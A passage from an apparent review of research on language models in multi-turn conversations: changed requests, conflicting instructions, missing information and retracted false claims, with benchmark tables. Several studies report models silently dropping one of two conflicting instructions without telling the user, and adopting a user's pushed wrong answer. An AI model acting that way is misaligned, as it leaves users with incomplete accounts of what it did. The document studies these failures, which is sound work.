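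These averages combine quite different results for maths and code. In maths, an accepted change lowered accuracy by 4.7 points more than the neutral questions did, and a rejected one by 9.0 points more. In code, the neutral questions lowered accuracy by 12 points, more than either decision did, which accounts for about two thirds of the overall 4.43-point drop. A tester who looked only at the overall figures would underestimate how much a change of mind affects accuracy in maths.

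### Why a rejected proposal does more harm

Chen and colleagues suggest that models treat whatever the user has mentioned as if it were still in effect. To check this, they added two models to the eight and looked at tasks that a model had solved in the Original version but failed after the user accepted or rejected a change. After a rejection, 59.6% of these wrong replies contained the rejected content, and after an acceptance, 31.0% contained the requirement that the user had replaced.

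In one problem, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny earns $0.50, and the model must work out how much more Jairus earns if each completes 20 tasks. The correct answer is $6. The user proposed raising Jairus's rate to $0.90 and then rejected the idea, but GPT-5.6-Luna used $0.90 and answered $8. Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake in a monthly budget problem, where the user raised a car payment from 20% to 21% of a paycheck but the model kept using 20%.

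The order of the values probably explains much of the difference between the two decisions. The message that accepts or rejects a proposal never repeats the number, so in both versions the proposed value is the last one mentioned for that requirement. A model that always uses the latest value will be right after an acceptance and wrong after a rejection, which requires going back to an earlier value. In the train example, the traveller might ask about arriving by noon and then write "no, forget that". A model that kept the noon deadline would recommend the 09:30 instead of the 07:30.

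The model's own replies may add to the problem, because the model answers the proposal before the user rejects it and may already have worked out a result with the new number. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a rejected proposal also lowered accuracy, by 7.52 points, when the entire exchange was in one message and the model had not yet replied. In the same setting, an accepted proposal lowered accuracy by 5.74 points.

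The check for rejected content covers explanations and code comments as well as the final answer, so it also counts replies that mention the rejected value only to dismiss it. Some of the errors may also have appeared by chance in a second run of the Original version.

### Stronger results in code

Across all four versions of the programming tasks, GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 85% and 93%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored between 86% and 95%. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent progress in conversational coding may have made models more robust on these tasks. Neither model was as robust in the other three domains.

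Some strong models' scores dropped considerably in code. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 88% in the Original version to 58% after the two neutral questions, and another model fell from 99% to 44% after an accepted change.

The changes in the programming tasks were also easy, because the user only proposed a new name for the function and the rest of the program could stay the same. A high score shows that a model kept track of a name, but not that it could rework a program after the user changed what it should do.

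### More changes, and two remedies

Repeated changes of mind lowered accuracy further. On four open-weight models, the largest with 26 billion parameters, one rejected proposal lowered accuracy from 47.6% to 32.2%, and four lowered it to 26.8%. Four rounds of neutral questions lowered it only to 39.5%. Further conversation after a decision did not help the models settle on the right requirement either. Four neutral rounds lowered accuracy by another 2.7 points after a rejection and by another 3.5 points after an acceptance.

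Chen and colleagues then trained the same four models to answer a long dialogue as they would answer a single message stating only the current requirements. Average accuracy over the four versions rose from 40.3% to 51.1%. But after a rejected proposal, the method did no better than ordinary training on correct answers (38.6% compared with 39.1%). Qwen3-8B's accuracy on maths problems with a rejected proposal fell from 37.9% to 23.3%.

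In the single-message control, where one message stated the current version directly, the eight models solved 90.9% of the revised tasks. They solved 49.9% when the revision came up during a conversation. A simpler remedy for a user who has changed her mind is therefore to open a new conversation and write out the whole request as it now stands, which should get her a better answer. Doing this in the old conversation may help less, since the superseded version would still be in the history, but the study did not test that.

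### Detecting a deadlock and reporting it

When two instructions are equally binding and cannot both be met, neither is the correct one to follow. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separately measures whether a model can detect such a conflict and how it responds. It starts from 100 detailed writing requests and adds requirements that contradict existing ones. For example, one request asks for an email of exactly five sentences and ends by asking for at least ten.

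For detection, they asked each model directly whether a request contained a conflict. Half of the requests in most sets did. They report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of real conflicts it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 score of 91.5% at telling the two kinds of request apart, compared with 87.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 84.9% for GPT-4o. Random guessing gives about 50%, but answering "yes" every time gives 67%, because precision is 50% and recall is 100%. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 67.1%, so its result is no evidence that it could tell the requests apart.

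To test how models resolve conflicts, the researchers gave them the contradictory requests as ordinary tasks and sorted the replies by whether they mentioned the conflict. When a request contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o wrote the text without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the six models tested, but it mentioned the conflict in only 45% of its replies. It asked the user which requirement to follow in 36% of all replies, and made a choice and explained it in 9%. Claude models mentioned conflicts more often when a request contained more of them. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share rose from 32% with one or two conflicts to 64% with five or six.

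The gap between the two tests resembles the appointment experiment, in which models noted the date and then gave outdated advice. The evidence here is less direct because the detection test tells the model to look for a conflict. A good score shows that the model can find one when asked, but not that it noticed the conflict while writing the email.

### Why silence looks like compliance

A reply that silently follows one of two conflicting instructions can still satisfy almost everything else in the request. Suppose a user asks for a five-sentence email but also gives a conflicting length. A five-sentence reply may have the right opening, keyword, tone and closing phrase. If a test checks eight requirements, including both lengths, the reply meets seven and appears to have only a small lapse. If the test checks only for five sentences, the reply gets full marks. Because the email is complete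 and fluent, the user may not realize that she asked for something impossible.

When conflicting instructions come from different sources, models that follow one also rarely tell the user they dropped the other. Laddha and colleagues took replies that had followed one of two conflicting instructions and searched them for phrases that mention a conflict or express doubt. At most 2.92% of these replies in any setting contained such a phrase. A keyword search can miss unusual wording, and the figure leaves out replies that chose neither instruction, such as those that only ask a question.

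When a model silently follows one of two conflicting instructions, a tester can swap their order and run the request again. If the model's choice changes with the order, it was not based on what the instructions mean. He, Zhang and colleagues found that models were more likely to satisfy a requirement when it came later in the request. In Laddha and colleagues' experiment, however, models followed the first of two conflicting lines in a message 72% to 95% of the time. The two studies used different models. He, Zhang and colleagues also added their contradictions to requests of well over 100 words, while Laddha and colleagues mostly used single lines. Neither result supports a general rule that models follow the first or the last instruction in a message.

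Telling a model to look for conflicts makes it report them, but also causes false alarms. Before each request, He, Zhang and colleagues added a prompt telling the model to check for conflicts and ask the user about any it found.

| Model | Asked about a real conflict, without the prompt | Asked about a real conflict, with the prompt | Asked although there was no conflict, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
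| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

With the prompt, GPT-4o-mini questioned more than half of the consistent requests, though no model had questioned any without it. If the test had included only contradictory requests, GPT-4o-mini would have tied with GPT-4o for the best result. A test of deadlocks therefore also needs consistent requests, to distinguish a model that detects conflicts from one that questions every request.

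## What happens when needed information is left out at first?

A user may leave out a fact the model needs. They may supply it later, or not at all.

People often leave needed information out of their prompts. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, cite an experiment in which people had to describe a complete task through a chat and conveyed all of it only 34% of the time. Their own experiment tests what happens when the missing details arrive one at a time.

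### One request in several pieces

Laban and colleagues took complete requests from existing benchmarks and split each one into pieces. The first piece gives the general aim, and each of the others adds one detail. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he will take to have 60. The first piece contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later pieces give the rate, the target and the melting separately. The right answer is 5 hours, because 8 snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains only 12. A model that uses the rate and the target to answer before it receives the detail about melting will give 3 hours.

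GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It sees the whole request and reveals at most one piece of it per message, choosing the piece that best fits the conversation and rewording it. Nobody tells the tested model that more details will follow. The conversation ends when the model answers correctly or the user runs out of pieces, so the model often gets several chances. Laban and colleagues inspected 200 conversations by hand and found that simulation errors had hurt the tested model's performance in about 2% of them.

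The experiment covered 600 requests and 15 models, from Llama 3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten runs of every request in each condition. There were six tasks:

- Code: write a Python function.
- Database: write a database query.
- Actions: write the commands that make other software carry out a request.
- Maths: solve a school maths problem.
- Data-to-text: write a caption for a table.
- Summary: summarize about 20 documents, with citations.

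Answers to the first four are marked right or wrong, and answers to the last two are scored from 0 to 100. As a control, the researchers also put all the pieces into one message as a list. The table shows the models' average scores.

| Task | Complete request | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Actions | 90 | 89 | 51 |
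| Maths | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Data-to-text | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summary | 22 | 21 | 14 |

In the control, the models kept about 95% of their performance on the complete request, so the pieces contain nearly all the necessary information and are worded clearly enough. Most of the loss comes from spreading the pieces over a conversation.

Spreading a task over several messages does no harm when each message can be handled separately. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document about as well when they received it two sentences at a time as when they received it all at once. A new sentence doesn't change the translation of earlier ones, whereas a new detail in a maths problem can change the whole answer. When Laban and colleagues divided 31 requests into two to eight pieces, both models did much worse with two pieces than with the whole request, and adding more pieces made little further difference.

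These 15 models date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer models lost about as much in Chen, Chen and colleagues' study of changed requests.

### What the 39% and the 35% measure

The abstract of Laban and colleagues' paper reports an average drop of 39%, but the caption of its first figure gives 35%. The 39% is a relative loss. For each model and task, the researchers divided the score on the split request by the score on the complete one, and these ratios averaged 61%.

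The paper doesn't explain the 35%, but it matches the drop in percentage points on the four tasks with right and wrong answers, where the average falls from 84 to 49. If the figure comes from there, the relative loss is 41%. The introduction gives a third figure, a fall from 90% to 65%, without naming the tasks or models it covers.

The 39% figure weights all six tasks equally, including the two on which models scored low even when given complete requests. The 35-point figure is easier to interpret because it means 35 more failures per hundred requests.

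### Aptitude and unreliability

A model that scores 60% might always solve the same 60 requests out of 100, or it might solve any request about 60% of the time. Laban and colleagues distinguish these cases with two measures, which they calculate from the ten scores for each request and then average over all requests:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile of the scores − 10th percentile of the scores

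The 90th percentile stands for the model's best runs and the 10th for its worst.

The paper illustrates this with ten requests, each run ten times. When the requests are complete, the model always solves nine of them and never solves the tenth. Its average score and aptitude are both 90, and its unreliability is 0. When the requests are split, the average falls to 60, which could happen in two ways:

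- The model always solves six requests and never solves the other four. Its aptitude falls to 60, and its unreliability stays at 0.
- The model can still solve nine requests, but it solves each of them in only six or seven of the ten runs. Its aptitude stays at 90, and its unreliability rises to 90.

A user who tries again gains nothing in the first case but has a good chance of success in the second.

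The actual results were closer to the second case. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, leaving a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs. The more capable models were also more reliable when given complete requests, but all the models were about equally unreliable when the requests were split.

Reducing the randomness in the model's choice of words did not solve the problem. Minimum randomness lowered GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points on complete requests. On split requests, unreliability was still about 30 points, even when the simulated user's randomness was also at the minimum. One different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

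The two measures are coarse when answers are either right or wrong. Whether a model solves a request in two of ten runs or in eight, its aptitude and unreliability on that request are both 100. A model could drop from ten successes to two without losing aptitude. The small fall in aptitude therefore shows only that the models could still solve most requests occasionally. Readers need the average score to see how often they did.

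### Guessing early and building on the guess

Laban and colleagues propose that the model guesses the missing details, gives a full answer too early and then builds on that answer instead of starting again. Suppose the traveller from York has so far asked only for the cheapest train on Friday, and the assistant recommends the 09:30, at £39. When she adds that she must arrive before 11:00, the assistant should go back to the timetable and choose the 07:30, but a model that builds on its first answer may stay with the 09:30.

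The conversations fit this explanation. In the code and maths tasks, models scored an average of 30.9 when they gave their first full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they gave it in the last fifth. Answers also grew longer as the conversations went on. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from complete requests, as we would expect if the models were patching old answers. Shorter replies were associated with better results in five of the six tasks.

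Models also made less use of information from the middle of the conversation. In the summary task, the user added documents at every turn. By the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from the latest turn, compared with 8% each for documents from the second and third turns.

These are correlations, and a request that leads a model to answer early may also be harder for other reasons. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the early guesses cause the loss, using five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final reply again. If the guesses are the cause, removing them should restore much of the performance.

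The replacements restored little performance, raising the average score by 2.7 points on a 100-point scale across 2,973 conversations. In a smaller sample, the score rose by 6.9 points. It rose by 6.8 when the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" to make each replacement as long as the original, so the benefit doesn't come from a shorter history.

Li and colleagues then chose 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than with the complete request, and replaced one reply at a time. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of these conversations, although most replacements did not change it. The 63.7% may overstate the effect, because the researchers made about six attempts per conversation and a failed run sometimes succeeds on another try.

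Early guesses clearly do harm in some conversations, but deleting them raises scores by only a few points on average, perhaps partly because it also deletes correct intermediate work. The models must also have trouble combining details that arrive in separate messages.

### Repeating everything at the end

An obvious fix is for the user to restate all the details. Laban and colleagues tested two versions of this on the four tasks with right and wrong answers. In one, the user added a final message containing every piece of information. In the other, each message repeated all the earlier pieces along with the new one.

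| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete request | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then all pieces at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Each message repeats all earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |

With the one-message control as the clean run, aggregate recovery after the final restatement is 47% for GPT-4o-mini and 55% for GPT-4o. Some of this recovery may come from the extra attempt at an answer. Repeating the pieces in every message recovers 34% for GPT-4o-mini and 19% for GPT-4o. An application could more realistically automate this second repair, since it cannot know which message will be the last.

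The final restatement contains the same pieces as the one-message control, but the models scored 18 and 14 points lower with the restatement. The main difference is that it follows the old conversation. For these two models, restating a request evidently works less well in the old conversation than in a new one, a question the study of changed requests left open. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new conversation.

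### Do models misunderstand what users mean?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, agree that performance drops but dispute the cause. They argue that an early guess is reasonable, because developers train models to be helpful and users dislike endless questions. The trouble, in their view, is that the model infers something other than what the user meant. They divide the task into two parts:

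P(reply | conversation) = sum over all possible intentions of P(reply | intention) × P(intention | conversation)

The first factor on the right is the model's ability to do a task once it knows what the user wants, and the second is its ability to infer what the user wants from the conversation. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the second factor. When a user leaves something out, the model fills in what an average user would mean, and a larger model only gets better at predicting the average user. They conclude that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap on their own.

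Laban and colleagues' one-message control is strong evidence against the broad form of this argument. By the last turn of a split conversation, the user has supplied every detail. The control contains the same details in much the same words, with no information about the user's habits. The models do nearly as well with it as with the original request, so what the user wrote is enough for them to infer what she wants. The simulated user does reword the pieces, but in the manual inspection, 96% of its messages conveyed exactly one full piece.

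The control does not rule out a narrower version of the argument. The simulated user never objects to a wrong guess and only adds the next detail, which the model may take as approval. The control contains no exchange in which this misunderstanding could arise. But this version is close to Laban and colleagues' own explanation, that the model relies too much on its earlier answers.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues put a second model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator reads the whole conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, and the assistant answers only that request. The mediator follows rules that another model derived from examples, each pairing a failed conversation with a single message that succeeded.

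The mediator raised GPT-4o-mini's average score on four tasks from 53.6% to 73.9%, GPT-5.2's from 48.5% to 72.6% and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's from 60.8% to 81.9%. These gains recovered 55% to 62% of the loss. Liu and colleagues gave the pieces in a logical order, which the original experiment did not do, so a jumbled order is not the main reason for the low scores without the mediator.

The mediator's success does not show that misread intentions were the cause, because the mediator automates the advice to consolidate everything and start a new conversation, which should help under either explanation. One of its published rules is to collect the details the user gave and ignore the assistant's replies, which would suit almost any user. The same kind of simulated user also took part throughout, so the mediator had few personal habits to learn. Liu and colleagues' results also lack a one-message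 control, which would have shown how much performance the rewriting itself loses.

Their paper also misleadingly describes the relative loss in Laban and colleagues' results as a constant 60% or so. That figure is roughly the share of performance the models kept, which ranged from 51% to 66%.

### Training a model to wait

If a model can solve a request when it arrives in one message, it can serve as its own teacher for the split version. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *FOUND IN CONVERSATION*, developed a training method based on this idea. It has two stages:

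1. The model learns from example conversations to hold back while details are missing, to ask for a specific detail when it can tell which one it needs, and to answer once it has everything. The final answers in these examples are correct ones that the model itself gave to the one-message version.
2. A copy of the original model, the teacher, sees all the pieces in one message. The model in training, the student, sees them spread over a conversation that includes its own earlier replies. Training brings the student's probabilities for each token of the final answer closer to the teacher's.

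The second stage minimizes the following loss:

loss = average over the answer's tokens of D(teacher's probabilities, student's probabilities)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The teacher and student have the same information about the task, so the student learns only to handle receiving it in pieces.

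The table shows accuracy on split maths problems before and after training. The recovery column shows aggregate recovery, which uses the untrained model's one-message score as the clean run and has a maximum of 100%.

| Model | All pieces in one message | Split, before training | Split, after training | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 100% |
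| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 76% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 82% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 75% |

The paper's headline result is that the trained models reach 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. Because the same models already reached 63% to 69% before training, the recovery column better shows what the method achieved. The effect is still large, and it contradicts Liu and colleagues' claim that training alone cannot close the gap, at least for this type of problem.

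Learning to wait accounted for only part of the improvement. For Llama-3.1-8B, the first stage raised accuracy from 44.7% to 55.6% and the second to 71.7%. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that removing early guesses is not enough. When the second stage used fixed replies instead of the student's own, accuracy reached only 60.0%.

Training lowered the smallest model's accuracy on problems given in a single message by 7.6 points. The other four models lost at most 4.4 points. After training, four of the five models used 17% to 33% fewer tokens per conversation because they no longer wrote long answers based on guesses.

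After brief additional training, the models also improved on database queries and software commands. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 31.4% to 62.0% on database requests split across messages, close to its one-message score of 65.4%. Phi-4 rose from 29.9% to 89.0% on split software commands, well above its original one-message score of 67.3%. Part of Phi-4's gain came from learning to follow the strict format rules, which the original model often broke, rather than from better recovery.

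The tests used about 100 maths problems and a cooperative simulated user who always supplied every detail eventually. In a preliminary check, the trained Llama-3.1-8B did about as well when the user stated false values and later corrected them as it did with the cooperative user. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the method would work as well on leading commercial models.

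### Condensing the history

An application can shorten what the model reads without changing the model. In *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a second model condenses the history after every four exchanges while the user continues the conversation. Hand-written examples show it when to keep the user's exact words, when to combine messages and when to drop an irrelevant one. A simple rule prevents condensing when the conversation is dense with information that the assistant keeps using.

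The method cut the history by up to 72% in conversations of ten exchanges. In the main test, which used Llama-3.3-70B on ten datasets, the reduction in tokens was statistically significant but the change in performance was not (p = 0.118). The table shows four of the datasets, all based on split requests.

| Task | Accuracy with full history | Accuracy with condensing | Tokens of history with full history | Tokens of history with condensing |
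|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 81.1% | 86.8% | 165 | 124 |
| Maths | 83.5% | 84.8% | 1,260 | 354 |
| Code | 74.7% | 77.3% | 539 | 272 |
| Database | 77.0% | 79.4% | 105 | 104 |

Database accuracy rose by 2.5 points even though the method removed almost nothing from those conversations. Much of that rise is probably due to chance, and the gains in maths and code are similar in size. The method also had less lost accuracy to recover than in the original experiment, where the same model scored only 35% on split database requests, so the set-ups evidently differ.

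Condensing helped more when Singh and colleagues inserted messages that were on topic but irrelevant to the task. These distractions lowered accuracy by about 8% with the full history, and condensing raised it by up to 7 points. Simply telling the model to summarize worked less well because the summaries often dropped details the user had specified. Liu and colleagues also found that summaries raised GPT-4o-mini's average only slightly, from 53.6% to 54.7%. Condensing is therefore useful mainly for saving tokens and filtering out distractions, and there is only weak evidence that it recovers the performance lost when a request is split across messages.

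### When the fact never arrives

So far, the user has always supplied the missing details in the end. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, studied questions that stay incomplete. They define a missing premise by counting the answers that follow from what the question states. Let P be the stated facts, Q the question and F(P, Q) the set of valid answers. Removing a fact leaves a smaller set P′, and the fact was essential if

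|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1

Information is essential if removing it changes the number of valid answers from exactly one to either none or more than one. For the train journey, the day of travel is essential, but the reason for the trip is not.

The researchers removed one number from each of 582 school maths problems and checked by hand that each had become unsolvable. GPT-4o judged the replies, counting a reply as correct if it identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing information.

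| Model | Tokens in reply to complete problem | Tokens in reply to incomplete problem | Correct replies to incomplete problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The last three models reason at length before answering. Their replies became two to four times as long when a fact was missing, while the replies of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 became slightly shorter. Fan and colleagues conclude that the extra reasoning does not help a model recognize an unsolvable problem. Most of the reasoning models they tested did worse than the ordinary ones, but o1 had the best result in the table, so a model that reasons at length can still decline to answer.

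The reasoning models usually detected that something was wrong. In 95.5% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt that the problem was solvable, on average by about the second step of its reasoning, but it mostly went on to give an answer. The appointment experiment showed a similar gap between detecting a problem and acting on it.

Fan and colleagues suspect, though they did not test this directly, that training rewards models for reaching correct answers and does too little to discourage needless reasoning. They showed that needless reasoning can spread when one model learns from another's output. After training on only 50 of DeepSeek-R1's replies to unsolvable formulas, Qwen2.5-7B wrote longer replies and less often declined to answer.

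All these models date from early 2025 or before. The habit may also be easier to correct than it appears from the table. The four models in Golsefid's test of graded perturbations usually recognized that information was missing, perhaps because she instructed them in the prompt not to invent an answer.

### Asking for the right fact

As with conflicting instructions, a fair test also needs requests that the model can answer without asking a question. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) includes both kinds of request in the same conversation. Its benchmark reveals one detail of a task per turn and labels each point in the conversation as underspecified or answerable. The 423 conversations contain 1,661 labelled points and cover maths, short programs and sentences based on data. In 21% of the conversations, the user supplies everything needed early on, so a model cannot succeed just by waiting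 for later turns.

Deciding which details were necessary was difficult. Eight people checked the first version of the benchmark and found that it often listed details as necessary when they only confirmed what anyone would assume. It would therefore have labelled some points in a conversation as underspecified when a sensible model could already answer. The researchers removed these details from the lists and dropped some conversations.

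Earlier messages can also supply what the latest one leaves out. *MTRAG-UN* (2026) adds human-written incomplete questions to the end of existing conversations. Three quarters of these questions continue the same or a similar topic, and the rest change the subject. The researchers had to filter out questions that the earlier conversation had accidentally made clear. For example, "Which train should I book?" is no longer incomplete if the traveller has already described her journey.

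Labels of this kind show whether a model asked at the right time, but not whether it asked for the right thing. When Chen, Wu and Leskovec prepared their training examples, they included a request for a specific detail only if an automated judge confirmed that the detail was both missing and necessary. "Which day are you travelling?" meets this standard, but "Would you like a window seat?" does not, because the answer wouldn't affect the choice of train.

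Their training examples still contain general requests for more information early in a conversation, when the model cannot yet tell what is missing. Someone who knows only that Jay is preparing for a snowball fight has no reason to ask how fast the snowballs melt. A test that required a specific question at every turn would penalize a model for failing to guess what the user was going to say.

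## Does a model return to normal once the perturbation is withdrawn?

A model can use a missing fact once the user supplies it, but a retracted false claim stays in the conversation history, and the model has to stop using it. Small models rarely return to their original answers after a retraction. Larger and newer models have a related weakness, since they often carry an error through to the end of a task.

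### Three rounds of pressure, then a retraction

The most direct test of recovery after a retraction is Shnaidman's experiment, in which the user pushes the same wrong answer throughout several messages and then withdraws it. He used 500 questions from MMLU-Pro and 500 from TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice set built around common misconceptions, and picked the wrong options at random before testing any model. The user first says that the wrong option might be the answer, then that she is pretty sure, and finally that it is definitely correct. Each time, she repeats the question and the model answers. She then tentatively suggests ignoring her preference, and the model answers once more. Her last message contains the repair and the final question.

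The models had to answer with a single letter. Shnaidman measured the probability the model gave each option's letter instead of sampling a final reply, so randomness in word choice could not affect the score.

He named his main measure after hysteresis, the physical effect by which iron stays magnetized after someone takes the magnet away:

hysteresis gap = probability of the pushed answer after the repair − its probability in the clean run

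On MMLU-Pro, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave the answer the user pushed for an average probability of 0.091 in the clean run and 0.925 under pressure. After the user asked it to reset the conversation and ignore the user's preference, the probability was still 0.726, so the request undid only about a quarter of the increase. The hysteresis gap, which is the difference between the probabilities after the reset and in the clean run, is 0.634 (calculated before rounding), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.598 to 0.672. Accuracy was 27.4% in the clean run and 8.6% after the reset.

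The gap depended heavily on the benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, it ranged from 0.182 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.734 for Gemma-2-2B. On TruthfulQA, three of the seven models had gaps between 0 and 0.04, and Llama-3.1-8B's was −0.058, so the pushed answer ended up less likely than at the start. Larger models mostly did better, but on MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-14B had a gap of 0.272, slightly more than the 7B version's 0.262.

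### When does a model count as restored?

A small hysteresis gap does not prove recovery. A model could become unsure and spread its probability evenly over all the options, which would make the pushed answer less likely without bringing back the right one. Shnaidman therefore requires five conditions, each based on averages over the 500 questions:

- The hysteresis gap is no more than 0.025 above or below zero.
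- Accuracy is no more than 0.010 below the clean run.
- The probability of the right answer is no more than 0.025 below the clean run.
- Entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options, is no more than 0.100 above the clean run.
- The probability of the model's favourite option is no more than 0.100 below the clean run.

With seven models and two benchmarks, there are 14 pairs to test. The table shows how many pairs each repair restored.

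| Repair step | What remains of the old conversation | Pairs restored |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks the model to reset and ignore her preference | Everything | 2 of 14 |
| The user admits that she was wrong | Everything | 2 of 14 |
| The system message warns against unsupported user claims | Everything | 2 of 14 |
| The user asks the model to check the answer internally | Everything | 3 of 14 |
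| A neutral note replaces the history | A remark that some options were discussed | 11 of 14 |
| A fresh statement of the task replaces the history | A remark that user claims are excluded | 12 of 14 |
| The experimenter deletes the history | Nothing | 14 of 14 |
| The experimenter deletes the history but keeps a reset request | Nothing | 14 of 14 |

The perfect score for deletion is expected, because the final prompt is identical to the one in the clean run. Deletion followed by a reset request is slightly more informative, since it shows that the request itself does no harm.

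The neutral note and the fresh statement are fixed texts that never mention the pushed answer, so the user's claim cannot have caused their two or three failures. The changed wording is a more likely cause, because the accuracy condition allows a loss of only five questions in 500. A summary written by a model might do worse, since it could carry the false claim into the new history.

The published counts do not quite match the criterion. After an ordinary reset, only two pairs have a gap within 0.025 of zero, and in one of them (Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA) accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.6%. At most one pair can therefore meet all five conditions, but the paper counts two. The count would make sense if the paper accepted negative gaps of any size, because Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA could then pass as well. This difference of one pair hardly affects the contrast between repairs that keep the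 history and repairs that replace it.

### How much of the history has to go?

Shnaidman also removed the pressure one step at a time, using five pairs with large gaps and the same final reset request. The average gap was 0.462 with the full history, 0.408 without the strongest message and 0.278 without the two strongest. It fell to 0.001 only when he removed all three.

One mild message, in which the user says the answer might be the wrong option and asks the model to reconsider, left more than half of the original gap. An application that filters out only the most insistent messages would miss much of the problem.

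The user does not have to endorse the wrong answer for this effect to occur. In another set of conversations, an earlier message only mentioned the wrong answer, and the model's reply was a fixed promise to rely on factual knowledge. The table shows the hysteresis gap after the same reset request, averaged over all 14 pairs.

| Earlier conversation | Hysteresis gap |
|---|---|
| No mention of the wrong answer | −0.002 |
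| A previous user's claim, labelled as no evidence | 0.046 |
| A statement that the answer is unsupported or incorrect | 0.072 |
| A neutral remark that some people mention the answer | 0.165 |
| Three rounds of user pressure | 0.303 |

Even telling the model that the answer was incorrect made the model slightly more likely to choose it. Pressure had the largest effect, but the pressure prompt also contained the answer three times instead of once, so the comparison does not separate the effect of insistence from that of repetition.

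Two more checks tested what the model retains. In the first, the user pushed the right answer instead, and the models gave it an average probability of 0.755 after the reset, so confident repetition is harmful only when the user is wrong. In the second, Shnaidman shuffled the option letters after the pressure. Qwen2.5-1.5B then chose the old letter about as often as chance, but it chose the pushed answer under its new letter on 55% of TruthfulQA questions and 60% of MMLU-Pro questions. This suggests that the model had mostly retained the content of the answer rather than its position in the list.

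### Evidence instead of deletion

Deleting the conversation is often impractical because the user may still need parts of it. When Shnaidman kept the whole history and added trusted evidence, the models chose the answer they had been pushed toward in 4.3% of cases, compared with 41.2% after a plain reset.

This evidence came from the answer key and practically gave the models the correct choice, so the result is best understood as an upper limit on what a search engine or a database could achieve. A real application would also have to establish that its evidence is more reliable than the user's claim.

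All of these results come from small models from 2024 that answered multiple-choice questions without writing out any reasoning. Shnaidman also tried open-ended questions, where the effect was weaker and varied more between models. The experiment shows clearly that a retraction and a deletion can have very different results, but it is weak evidence of how large the difference is in a current commercial assistant.

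### Errors that nobody withdraws

*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives eight newer models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a harder test, in which nobody points out the error. Its benchmark, SciARP, divides each of 620 problems in biology, chemistry, mathematics and physics into a conversation of 3 to 13 turns, in which later steps use earlier results.

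The benchmark has 13 types of perturbation in four groups:

- Understanding: unusual terms, changed units, ambiguous symbols or a missing condition.
- Evidence: a false premise, a wrong citation, altered data or conflicting sources.
- Reasoning: a statement that contradicts earlier results, a causal claim that a correlation does not support, or a misleading suggestion about the method.
- Conclusion: encouragement to sound more certain than the evidence allows, or to agree with an authority.

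Lyu and colleagues ran each task with and without the perturbation, three times each, and let the model respond freely in both versions. If they had instead inserted the error into a finished conversation, the model's later replies would have been responses to the error-free version.

They graded every turn from the perturbation onwards, and the same turns in the clean run, on three measures. Information correctness measures whether the facts and values at a turn are right. Task progression measures whether the turn produces what the next step needs, and reasoning validity measures whether the turn's result is correct and properly derived. Task accuracy applies to the whole conversation and requires both the right final answer and a valid solution. The table shows the average losses in percentage points.

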